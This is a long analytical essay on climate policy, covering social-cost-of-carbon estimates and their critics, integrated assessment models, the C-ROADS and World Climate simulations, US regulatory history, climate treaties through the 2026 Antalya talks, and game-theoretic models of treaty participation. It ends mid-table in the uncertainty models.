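Estimates of the social cost of CO2 have risen a lot. Nordhaus put it at $12 in 2011, and DICE now gives $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020. In 2022, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* broke down a similar increase, starting from $44 in the 2016 version of DICE. New climate modelling, new projections of population and income, and a 3% discount rate raised the estimate to $59. New damage estimates raised it to $80. Lowering the discount rate to 2% raised it to $185, accounting for about three-quarters of the total increase.

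The more recent estimates are even further apart. Barrage and Nordhaus get $32 with a constant discount rate of 5%, $87 at 3%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%. The economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated in 2024 that each degree of global warming lowers world output by about 12%, which implies a social cost of more than $1,000 a tonne. In 2025, *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* gave values from $26 to $1,800, depending on three inputs. Switching from a high discount rate to a low one multiplied the result by between 11 and 16, and using a more pessimistic damage function multiplied it by a little over 3. The amount of warming, which climate scientists have worked for decades to predict, made the least difference, since assuming 3°C instead of 1.5°C multiplied the result by 2 at most.

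### Can a modeller get any answer?

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thinks modelers' freedom to choose inputs makes the models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he points out that if Nordhaus and Stern had swapped inputs, Nordhaus would have got the high social cost of carbon and Stern the low one.

Pindyck is harshest about damage functions, which he says modellers make up. No economic theory determines the shape of the curve, and nobody has data on how 5°C of warming affects a modern economy. Nordhaus once supported his damage estimates with a figure from the IPCC, which had taken it from a survey of models like his. The shape matters mainly at high temperatures. If the exponent in the DICE damage function were 3 instead of 2, and the curve still passed through a 3.1% loss of output at 3°C, the loss at 6°C would be 25% instead of 12%.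 Barrage and Nordhaus accept that their curve is not suitable above about 4°C, but Pindyck thinks the possibility of a catastrophe is the main reason to cut emissions hard.

Warming might also slow economic growth, whereas the DICE damage function only reduces each year's output by a percentage. Pindyck cites a study of 136 countries that found an effect on growth. If growth fell from 2% to 1.9% a year, the world would be about 9% poorer after a century than it would otherwise have been.

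Modellers often deal with uncertainty by running a model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from a range. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, objects that nobody knows the right range, and that random draws can't make up for not understanding how warming affects the economy. He would rather ask experts how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. He also worries that a large computer model gives a "veneer of scientific legitimacy" to what is really its author's opinion.

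Pindyck still sees a case for a carbon tax, starting at the official US figure of the time, and compares cutting emissions to buying insurance. Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* says that opponents of climate policy have misinterpreted his conclusions.

Metcalf and Stock agree with much of his diagnosis. They say that disputes over discounting reflect "fundamentally different perspectives or philosophies" and don't expect anyone to resolve them soon. But they argue that regulators need some number, that the true figure is certainly above zero, and that a published model is easier to check and improve than the opinions of a panel. They are also more hopeful than he is about damage functions, because researchers are now separately estimating the effects of heat and storms on health, crops and property. Barrage and Nordhaus add that the recent estimates they compared are close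 together when they use the same discount rate. This is a fair point about those models, but the 2025 aviation study found a threefold gap between damage functions at the same rate.

Whether a cost estimate helps bring agreement depends on who is using it. Within one country, somebody has the authority to choose a discount rate and tell every ministry to use it. Nobody has that authority over 200 governments, and each can bring a respectable model that supports its position.

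Even so, the dispute does not fully explain weak climate policy. Barrage and Nordhaus put the world's average carbon price at about $6 a tonne, less than a fifth of the $32 they calculate at a 5% discount rate. Governments could have charged several times as much without first resolving the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus.

### The models behind the IPCC's scenarios

Most of the emissions scenarios in IPCC reports come from a different kind of model. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, calls these detailed process models, as opposed to highly aggregated ones such as DICE. They represent power stations, steelworks, vehicles and farmland separately, and many put no price on climate damage. Instead, the user sets a limit, such as 2°C, and the model calculates the cheapest way to stay within it. So Pindyck's complaint about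 invented damage functions mostly doesn't apply to them.

Their critics focus on carbon removal. In many of the scenarios, people remove billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air later this century, typically by growing crops, burning them for power and burying the carbon dioxide. In 2015 the climate scientist Kevin Anderson looked at 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of staying below 2°C and found that 344 relied on large-scale removal. He and his colleague Glen Peters later called this a high-stakes gamble, since people later in the century would have to live with the extra warming if the technology failed.

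Discounting is part of why removal looks so attractive. Suppose removing a tonne in 2080 will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5%, which is common in these models, that equals only $14 in 2025, so the model will use it instead of a cut that costs $50 now.

Modellers can answer that governments asked them how to meet a fixed target while emissions kept rising, which left few options other than large-scale carbon removal. They have also published alternatives, including a pathway in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C with much lower energy use, in which planting trees was the only form of removal. By contrast, Barrage and Nordhaus, who allow no net removal before 2120, found no feasible path to 1.5°C. The scenarios with large removals may have made it easier for governments to keep an ambitious target while putting off emissions cuts. It's hard to know whether governments would have acted sooner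 or dropped the target if modellers had given a blunter answer.

### C-ROADS and World Climate

DICE and the detailed process models are tools for specialists. C-ROADS, which the non-profit Climate Interactive developed with researchers at MIT, is a much simpler climate model that anyone can run on a laptop in about a second. Diplomats had already worked with a shared model, RAINS, in the European acid rain talks.

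A C-ROADS user divides the world into anywhere from one to 15 blocs. For each bloc, the user enters the year in which emissions stop growing, the year in which they start to fall, and how fast they fall. Two sliders control deforestation and tree planting. The program then shows the resulting carbon dioxide concentration, temperature, sea level and ocean acidity up to 2100. Users who distrust the default climate sensitivity can change it and see how much difference it makes.

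Policymakers, including climate negotiators at the US State Department, have used C-ROADS. Far more people have encountered it in *World Climate*, a role-play lasting one and a half to three hours. Participants split into six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries and other developing countries. Each gets a two-page briefing and decides on its emissions, its forests and how much money it will give to or ask from a climate fund. A facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS in front of everyone. In *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) say that in their experience the first-round pledges always miss the 2°C goal, often leading to about 3.3°C of warming, much like the real Paris pledges. The delegations then negotiate again.

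Many participants are surprised that the concentration of carbon dioxide keeps rising after they have cut emissions slightly. The facilitator compares the atmosphere to a bathtub, where the water rises as long as the tap adds more than the drain removes. People currently emit about twice as much carbon dioxide as land and sea take up, so levelling off emissions isn't enough to level off the concentration.

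More than 42,000 people in 77 countries played *World Climate* between August 2015 and May 2018. Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed the 2,042 participants in 39 sessions before and after they played, and got usable answers from 42%. The share who understood the bathtub problem rose from 33% to 50%, and the share who attributed climate change to human activity rose from 74% to 85%. Feelings of urgency, hope and stated intention to act rose slightly, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets gained about as much as the others, which is encouraging because US opinion on climate change largely follows party lines.

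People who learned more did not become more likely to say they intended to act, but those who felt more urgency and hope did. This weakens the case that better information produces agreement by itself, although the evidence is only a correlation between survey answers.

The study had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether participants did what they said they would. Rooney-Varga and colleagues report large gains among people who started with the lowest scores, while those with the highest scores fell slightly. They say the high scorers had no room to improve. But people who score unusually low on one survey tend to score higher on the next whatever happens in between, so some of the large gains may be regression to the mean. Participants also had nothing to lose, since a business student playing India can give up coal without putting any miners out of work.

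C-ROADS did more for the real talks by showing how far the pledges fell short. Before the Paris conference, Climate Interactive added up the national pledges and calculated that they would lead to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Another group, Climate Action Tracker, got 2.7°C from the same pledges, mainly because it made different assumptions about what countries would do after 2030, when most of the pledges ended. Under either estimate, governments could no longer plausibly claim that their pledges would limit warming to 2°C. Delegations in *World Climate* see the shortfall and try again within the hour, whereas countries are expected to submit new pledges every five years under the Paris Agreement.

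### The official figure in the United States

The social cost of carbon had more direct effects in the United States, where courts could require officials to use it. In 2006 the US highway safety agency set fuel economy standards for light trucks and counted the benefit of lower carbon dioxide emissions as zero because it considered the estimates too uncertain. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008. It accepted that there was a range of values but held that the value was "certainly not zero".

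The agency then proposed $7 a tonne, the average of $14 and zero. Five months later it was using $2 for damage within the United States and $33 for damage worldwide. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had its own numbers, so the Obama administration set up a working group to agree on one set for the whole government. The group ran DICE and two other models 150,000 times at each of three discount rates, and took 3% as its central rate without claiming that it was the correct one. These are the main official figures since then, in the dollars of different years:

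| Year | President | Dollars per tonne | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Obama | 21 | A common method for all agencies |
| 2013 | Obama | 33 | New versions of the three models |
| 2017 | Trump | 1–7 | Only damage within the US counted; 7% rate added |
| 2021 | Biden | 51 | Worldwide damage counted again |
| 2023 | Biden (EPA) | 190 | 2% discount rate and new damage studies |
| 2025 | Trump | None | Agencies told to leave it out unless the law requires it |

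Little of this change came from new evidence about the climate. The first Trump administration used the same models as the Obama administration, but at the same 3% discount rate its figure was about a seventh as large because it ignored damage in other countries. Leaving out that damage is a form of free riding. The Obama administration had counted worldwide damage partly because it expected other governments to count damage to the United States.

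The dispute has since moved from the size of the social cost of carbon to whether power plant emissions should be regulated at all. *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial With Plan to Repeal Power Plant* (Gross, 2026) reports that the EPA revoked its limits on greenhouse gases from power plants in September 2026, arguing that these emissions do not contribute to dangerous air pollution. The repeal could also prevent future administrations from regulating them, according to CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* (2026). If the repeal survives in court, there will be no power plant rule in which to use a social cost of carbon.

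The official figure did affect decisions while it was in use. Agencies used it to justify energy efficiency standards, fuel standards for trucks and the Obama administration's plan to limit emissions from power plants. Metcalf and Stock also describe a 2014 case in which the Bureau of Land Management had approved a lease for Arch Coal to expand its mining in a national forest in Colorado. The bureau's preliminary analysis had used the official figure to put a price on the emissions. After a bureau economist warned in an email that the figure was controversial, the final version left the cost out, claiming that no standard method was available. A federal judge pointed out that the bureau had already used one and threw out the lease approval. Neither the bureau nor the company appealed.

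## What governments agreed and what happened to emissions

Governments reached five main agreements on climate change between 1992 and 2023. Over the same years, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about two-thirds, though they might have risen more without the agreements.

Participation is the share of world emissions that comes from countries taking on a commitment. Depth is how much further those countries promise to cut than they would have cut anyway, and compliance is the fraction of the promise they deliver. Multiplying these gives a rough measure of what an agreement achieves:

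fall in world emissions = participation × depth × compliance

An agreement that countries only partly keep can cut emissions more than one they keep fully. If countries producing 90% of world emissions promise an extra 2% cut and deliver all of it, world emissions fall by 1.8%. If countries producing 30% promise an extra 20% cut and deliver half of it, world emissions fall by 3%. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that governments often comply with treaties because they promised little beyond what they already intended to do.

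### From Rio to Dubai

Here is roughly how much fossil carbon dioxide the world emitted in the year of each agreement, and what the IPCC had most recently concluded about human influence on the climate:

| Agreement | Fossil CO2, billion tonnes | IPCC's latest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| UN convention, 1992 | 23 | Clear detection unlikely for a decade or more |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 24 | A "discernible" human influence |
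| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | 32 | Humans very likely (over 90%) caused most recent warming |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 35 | Extremely likely (over 95%) |
| Dubai text, 2023 | 38 | Human influence is "unequivocal" |

The 1992 convention has 198 parties, including almost every country. They agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level but didn't define that level. Rich countries and the former Soviet bloc also accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. They met this aim as a group, mostly because the former communist economies had collapsed, but US emissions rose by about 15%.

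Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries accepted binding emissions limits for 2008–2012, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels, while China and other developing countries accepted none. The US Senate had voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that bound only industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part had complied, though nine of them had to buy credits for cuts made elsewhere. But these countries produced only 24% of the world's greenhouse gases in 2010.

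Nada Maamoun estimated in 2019 that Kyoto left its members' emissions about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been. Those members produced 24% of world emissions, so this lowered the world total by about 1.7%, or roughly one year's growth at the time. The effect may have been smaller. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr also found a 7% fall within the member countries, but no fall in the emissions from producing everything those countries consumed, because they imported more. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler found little evidence of any effect.

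Kyoto also required any country that exceeded its limit to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30%. This penalty didn't make the agreement self-enforcing, because a government could avoid it by leaving. Canada was far over its limit and announced in December 2011 that it was leaving. Its environment minister said that staying would cost C$14 billion.

In Copenhagen in 2009, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, wrote an accord. A handful of countries refused to accept it, so the conference only "took note" of it. More than 140 countries later associated themselves with the accord, and their pledges, which each country chose for itself, covered over 80% of world emissions. The United States met its 2020 target with help from the drop in emissions during the pandemic. Rich countries had also promised poorer ones $100 billion a year in climate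 finance by 2020, but reached that amount two years late.

The Paris Agreement made self-chosen pledges the basis of a treaty. Its parties aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Participation was nearly complete, with 195 parties at its peak, but the only binding duties are procedural, and some countries neglect even those. Only about two-thirds of countries had submitted the pledges due in 2025, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints the summary of UNEP's latest annual assessment of emissions and pledges.

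Compliance with the pledges is mixed. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* reports that, on UNEP's 2025 figures, seven members of the G20 group of large economies were likely to meet their 2030 targets with existing policies and nine were not. In a thread on UNEP's newer report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) notes that countries on track have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway. This is a reason to discount their success, and it is the problem that Downs and his colleagues described.

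At the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, the parties called on one another for the first time to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels". Every party accepted the text, but it doesn't specify how much coal, oil or gas any country should give up, or by when, so nobody can check compliance.

Over three decades, the science became firmer and more countries took part, but the obligations became looser. Negotiators loosened them to get both China and the United States to join, not because of the science. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006, which made a treaty without Chinese commitments nearly pointless, and the US Senate was never going to ratify binding limits.

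### How the Antalya Pact failed

COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, was due to finish on 20 November 2026 but ended on the 22nd, after the longest session in the history of the talks. Turkey held the presidency and Australia ran the negotiations. Together they proposed a cover decision, the political statement that usually sums up a conference, and called it the Antalya Pact.

The draft pact reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal, acknowledged that temperatures would pass 1.5°C in the coming years, and warned that the remaining carbon budget was shrinking rapidly, according to *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026). It set an ambition for electricity to supply 35% of the energy that consumers use by 2035, and for carbon capture to reach billions of tonnes. But it didn't explicitly mention a transition away from fossil fuels. It did recall the Dubai agreement as a whole, according to an Associated Press report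 cited in Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026). The parties were therefore disputing whether to repeat wording on the transition that they had all accepted in Dubai three years earlier.

At least 32 countries rejected the text, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026). They included the EU's 27 members, the UK, Norway, Panama and some climate-vulnerable states, such as Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands.

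There are several accounts of who was to blame:

- **The oil exporters.** European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a coalition led by Saudi Arabia, and including Russia, that blocked any language on fossil fuels. The coalition also refused to let the electrification target refer to "clean energy".
- **The EU.** Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, accuse the EU of threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition. They report that many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite its faults.
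- **Rich countries in general.** The African Group could have supported the texts but objected to what they offered on money. The pact promised to triple finance for adapting to climate change by 2035 without giving a baseline or a sum, and negotiators had dropped a proposal for at least $120 billion a year.
- **The EU again, over trade.** Sources in the presidency told Hürriyet Daily News, for *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade.

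The number of countries on each side is also in dispute. European Parliament Research says more than 130 parties refused the pact. The political scientist Jennifer Allan, who was in the hall, thinks this figure is overstated. In The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), she explains that around 130 countries had backed a letter asking for the Dubai commitment to appear in the outcome, an easy step for a delegation, and that far fewer objected to the pact. Chatterjee and Kung say the negotiating groups that didn't support the EU's request include more than 100 developing countries. The two totals can't both be right as counts of firm positions, and some countries probably signed a letter that expressed a different view from their negotiating group's.

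Most of these accounts are compatible. The Saudi-led coalition would not accept explicit words on fossil fuels, the EU would not accept a pact without them, and under the consensus rule either refusal was enough to block agreement. The claim that Saudi Arabia had already given way is the exception, and it would shift much of the blame to the EU. But it comes from unnamed officials who had to explain why the conference failed, and the EU's public objections were about fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung also rely on unnamed sources for what happened in private.

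None of the accounts gives a shortage of information as a reason for the failure. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said afterwards that there was "no ambiguity in the science". A better climate forecast would not obviously have changed anyone's vote, but a better mediator might have, if the presidency is right about how close the two sides came.

The talks had also stalled on this point for the second year running. At COP30 in Brazil, the parties reached no consensus on fossil fuels, so the hosts promised to write a voluntary roadmap for the transition, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025).

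### What the parties did agree in Antalya

The parties at COP31 agreed on 36 agenda items, by the presidency's count, contrary to some newspaper reports that the conference ended with no agreement. They extended by three years their work on a just transition, meaning help for workers and communities that depend on polluting industries. They agreed on rules for a two-year programme on climate finance and moved a fund for adaptation fully under the Paris Agreement. They also reviewed a fund for countries hit by climate disasters, which had received 176 requests worth about $2.8 billion.

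Governments agreed more easily on committees and funds than on emissions. Chatterjee and Kung's list of failed items includes the work programme on cutting emissions and the guidance on what national pledges should contain. Both go to the next conference, in Addis Ababa in November 2027.

Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries pledged to help raise electricity's share of final energy use worldwide to 35% by 2035, Carbon Brief reports. The share is about a fifth today. The pledge didn't need consensus, so no country could block it. But it has no penalty and doesn't specify that the electricity must be clean, so a country could contribute by charging electric cars with coal power. Even that might save some fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than combustion engines.

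### Who is outside

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. It first left in 2020 under President Trump and rejoined in 2021 under President Biden. Iran, Libya and Yemen signed the agreement but never ratified it.

No country has yet left the 1992 convention. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave, but a withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice. If the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, does leave, it will no longer have to report its emissions under either treaty.

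### Emissions, pledges and projected warming

Fossil fuel emissions may have fallen slightly in 2026. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 0.4% less than in 2025. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range of estimates from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Oil use dropped because of the conflict with Iran, and that part of the decline may not last.

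Deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use add another 5.1 billion tonnes, up from the year before. This brings the total to 43.3 billion, and no earlier year was higher (Katz-Rosene, 2026, *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*). At this rate, people will use up the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C in less than four years.

UNEP's 2026 assessment also includes the other greenhouse gases, converting each to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. By this measure, emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, nearly the same as in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by a combined 7.2 billion.

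UNEP also compares what governments have pledged with what their goals would require. The cuts below are relative to 2025:

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if governments keep them in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

Meeting the requirement for 2°C would give a two-in-three chance of success, and meeting the one for 1.5°C about an even chance. UNEP no longer considers it possible to limit warming to 1.5°C without first going well past it. In its most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and then falls as people remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century. That is more than seven years of today's emissions, and UNEP is unsure whether removal on that scale is possible.

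UNEP expects about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). A year earlier, in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), UNEP expected 2.3–2.5°C if governments kept their pledges, and warned that the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would add about 0.1°C.

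### The case that climate policy partly worked

A defender of climate diplomacy can point out that these projections used to be much worse. In 2015, Climate Action Tracker calculated that the policies of the time would lead to about 3.6°C of warming by 2100. By 2025 its estimate had fallen to 2.6°C, almost exactly the warming it had expected under the original Paris pledges. National policies therefore seem to have roughly caught up with promises that nobody could enforce.

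A whole degree is a big improvement, and it nearly halves the expected loss of output under the damage function in DICE. Growth in total carbon dioxide emissions has also slowed, from 1.7% a year in the previous decade to 0.3% a year over the past decade.

Part of the fall in projected warming probably comes from corrected forecasts. Many older projections assumed that the world would burn far more coal than now looks likely under any policy. UNEP also attributed 0.1°C of the improvement in its 2025 projections to updated methods. But corrected forecasts can't explain all of the slowdown, because much of it has already happened in actual emissions.

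### How much credit national policy deserves

Researchers have not been able to fully separate the effects of treaties, national policies and cheap technology on emissions, partly because each affects the others. The Kyoto studies suggest that the treaty's direct effect was small. Estimates of the effect of national policies are larger but vary widely.

Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser compared climate laws in 133 countries with those countries' emissions from 1999 to 2016. They estimated that by 2016 the laws were cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes a year, which would make world emissions about a seventh lower than without the laws. They allowed for lasting differences between countries, but a government may pass more climate laws when its emissions are about to fall anyway, so the true effect could be smaller.

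In a stricter 2024 study, Annika Stechemesser and colleagues searched emissions data from 41 countries for sudden large falls, then checked which of 1,500 policies could have caused them. They found 63 successes, which together cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes. Most of the 1,500 policies produced no large fall that the method could detect. The method would miss a policy that lowers emissions slowly over twenty years, so the study's total is closer to a minimum.

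Some of these national policies exist because of treaties. The EU set up its emissions trading system in 2005 largely to meet its Kyoto target. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated that the system cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2008 and 2016, even though permits were cheap for most of that time. In a study that compares countries with and without a law, those cuts would count as an effect of the EU's law, even though the Kyoto target was a main reason for it.

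### Why solar, wind and batteries became cheap

The International Renewable Energy Agency calculates that between 2010 and 2024 the average cost of electricity fell by 90% for new large solar farms and by 70% for new onshore wind farms, while the cost of battery storage projects fell by 93%. The Global Carbon Project says that solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand.

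Solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Each doubling of the total number ever made has lowered the price by about 20%. After ten doublings, when the total is about a thousand times as large, the price should be

0.8¹⁰ = 0.11

or 11% of what it was. So whoever buys panels while they are still expensive helps to make them cheap for everyone else. Nobody wants to go first, and a country that waits can free ride on the ones that didn't.

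Germany was one of the first countries to subsidize solar power. From 2000, German law guaranteed new solar installations about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, several times the market price, and households paid for this through their electricity bills. Chinese companies built factories to supply the German market and then others. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed about 60% of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012 to government policies that expanded the market. They also found that research, much of it publicly funded, played a large role. On this evidence, cheap solar power was largely a result of government policy, rather than luck that made up for failed climate policy.

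It's harder to credit the treaties. Gregory Nemet's 2019 history, *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, traces the technology through American research, Japanese and German subsidies and Chinese mass production. The governments acted for many reasons, including the oil shocks of the 1970s, opposition to nuclear power and the wish to build an export industry. Lithium-ion batteries improved first in camcorders and laptops. Half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles now avoid are in China, according to the Global Carbon Project, and no treaty has set a binding limit on China's emissions.

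Supporters of the Paris Agreement reply that a shared goal changed what companies and governments expected. UNEP credits the agreement with lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). It could plausibly have done so by leading countries to set net-zero targets. The parties in Paris asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming, which appeared in 2018 and showed that meeting that goal would require net zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050. By late 2021, countries producing about 90% of the world's output had announced net-zero targets of some kind. A company deciding whether to build a battery factory could reasonably take those targets as a sign of future demand.

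But almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, so researchers have no comparison group, and nobody knows how many of those factories would exist without it. The agreement probably helped somewhat, but less than the subsidies did.

Economic models were supposed to help guide the bargaining, but they largely missed the fall in solar costs. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections from integrated assessment models of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Governments that relied on those projections would have greatly overestimated the cost of deep cuts. Better forecasts might therefore have helped by showing governments that a deal would be cheaper.

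Cheap technology also reduces the need for a deal. In the invented example where cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country $50 and saves it $4, the country won't make the cut without an agreement. If the cost falls to $3, it will make the cut for its own benefit, whatever its neighbours do. Much of the recent progress seems to have come about this way. Cheap technology helps less with the cuts that are still expensive, and it leaves oil exporters worse off.

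### What failed and what did not

In 34 years, governments have not agreed on how much fossil fuel each of them may burn, or on any lasting penalty for burning too much. They have also missed some of the goals they set together. Greenhouse gases in the air have not stabilised as the 1992 convention intended, and warming can no longer be stopped at 1.5°C. It can still be kept below 2°C, but current pledges are too weak to achieve that.

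Nearly all governments agreed on the science, a temperature goal and a common system of reporting. Emissions now grow much more slowly than they used to, and analysts expect up to a degree less warming by 2100 than they once did. Most of this progress seems to have come from national policies and the technologies they helped make cheap. The climate record is therefore evidence against the claim that better information produces binding limits on a valuable industry, but it is much weaker evidence that better information achieves nothing.

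## When better information helps bargaining and when it hurts

Even if every government knew exactly what climate change would cost it and what each cut in emissions would cost, most might refuse to join a treaty that would leave them all better off. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s with simple mathematical models, in which they can change what countries know and keep everything else the same. They can't do that in real climate talks. Better information helps countries in some of these models and hurts them in others.

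### Why so few countries sign

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled treaties that no outside authority can enforce, and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. In the simplest version of his model, each country's payoff is

payoff = γ × Q − q² ÷ 2

Q is total abatement by all countries, and q is the country's own. The benefit parameter, γ, is how much the country gains from each unit of abatement, wherever it happens. The last term is the cost, which rises faster the more the country abates.

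First, each country decides whether to join the agreement. Then the members choose the abatement that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. An outsider stops when the next unit would cost more than γ, so it abates γ. A member also counts the benefit to the other members, so it abates the sum of the members' γs. The agreement is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

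Suppose that γ is 1 for everyone and that k countries have joined. Each member abates k and each outsider abates 1. A member that leaves reduces its own abatement by k − 1. The k − 1 countries that remain each abate one unit less, because they no longer count the leaver's benefit. The leaver therefore loses 2(k − 1) in benefits and saves (k² − 1) ÷ 2 in costs. It stays only if

2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1) ÷ 2

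which means that k can be at most 3. With four members, a leaver loses 6 and saves 7.5. The number of countries in the world doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit is three whether there are ten countries or 200.

*The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives an example with ten identical countries. Without a treaty, each gets a payoff of 3,800. If all ten cooperated, each would get 20,000. Only three sign, and they get 4,600 each, while the seven outsiders get 6,200 each. Joining would reduce an outsider's payoff to 5,600, so no fourth country signs. The treaty achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

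A stable coalition isn't always limited to three countries. If the benefit of each extra unit of abatement shrinks as the total grows, the stable number can be anything from none to all, depending on the costs and benefits. But Barrett found that many countries join only when full cooperation would achieve little more than each country acting alone. The only punishment for leaving is that the remaining members abate less, and they will do that only as far as it is in their interest. One country's departure from a large coalition hardly changes how much abatement is in the others' interest, so the punishment is small, while a country can gain a lot by leaving a demanding treaty.

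Real countries meet every year, so they could threaten to stop cooperating for good if anyone cheats. In the simple model, this threat would sustain full cooperation among any number of countries, provided they value next year at least half as much as this year. Barrett doesn't think countries would carry out the threat, because after a breach they would all gain by cooperating again. In the FAO report he therefore allows only punishments that countries would have no reason to call off. In one example with 100 countries, all 100 can sustain full cooperation when a unit of abatement costs 0.65. When it costs 0.99, they would gain more than twice as much from cooperating, but at most 67 could sustain it.

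The climate treaties fit this pattern loosely. Nearly every country joined the 1992 convention, which has no binding emissions limits. Only 36 took full part in the Kyoto Protocol, which did have them, though that is still many more than three.

Later models mostly agree with Barrett's. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of them and reports that, without additional incentives, typically only two or three countries join. Much depends on what a country expects to happen after it leaves. It will usually leave if it expects the others to carry on, but every country stays in models that assume the whole agreement would collapse. The paper also shows that charging countries for leaving can make stable coalitions larger. Kyoto had no such charge, so Canada could escape its penalty by withdrawing.

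In Barrett's model, each country knows all the costs and benefits, and the treaty's members find the best terms for the group and keep to them. The first three of the five links between information and agreement are already in place, but the treaty fails because too few countries are willing to sign.

### The veil of uncertainty

The owners in a block of flats will probably find it easier to agree on how to share the cost of future leaks before they know whose ceiling will leak. The political scientist Oran Young made this argument about treaties in 1994, borrowing the phrase "veil of uncertainty" from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. Countries that don't know whether they will win or lose have less reason to haggle over their share. In 1989, the economist Richard Cooper had suggested the opposite, that countries would agree only once most of the uncertainty was gone.

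*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) models Young's side of the argument with three countries. Similar countries form coalitions more easily, and countries are more alike before they learn how a problem will affect them. So negotiating early helps, and better science can do harm if it arrives before the treaty.

Finus and Pintassilgo (2009) study this in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*, using the payoff formula above. Suppose countries A, B and C know that their benefit parameters are 1, 2 and 3, but not which country has which, so each expects its own to be 2.

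If all three join, each abates 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and the total is 18. Each expects a payoff of 2 × 18 − 6² ÷ 2 = 18. If one left, it would abate 2 and the other two would abate 4 each, for a total of 10. The leaver would expect 2 × 10 − 2² ÷ 2 = 18, the same as if it stayed. Finus and Pintassilgo assume that a country joins when it is indifferent, so all three join.

Now suppose that they learn before deciding that A's parameter is 1, B's is 2 and C's is 3. The payoffs are:

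| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three join | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| This country leaves and the other two stay | 10.5 | 18 | 22.5 | 51 |
| Nobody joins | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 29 |

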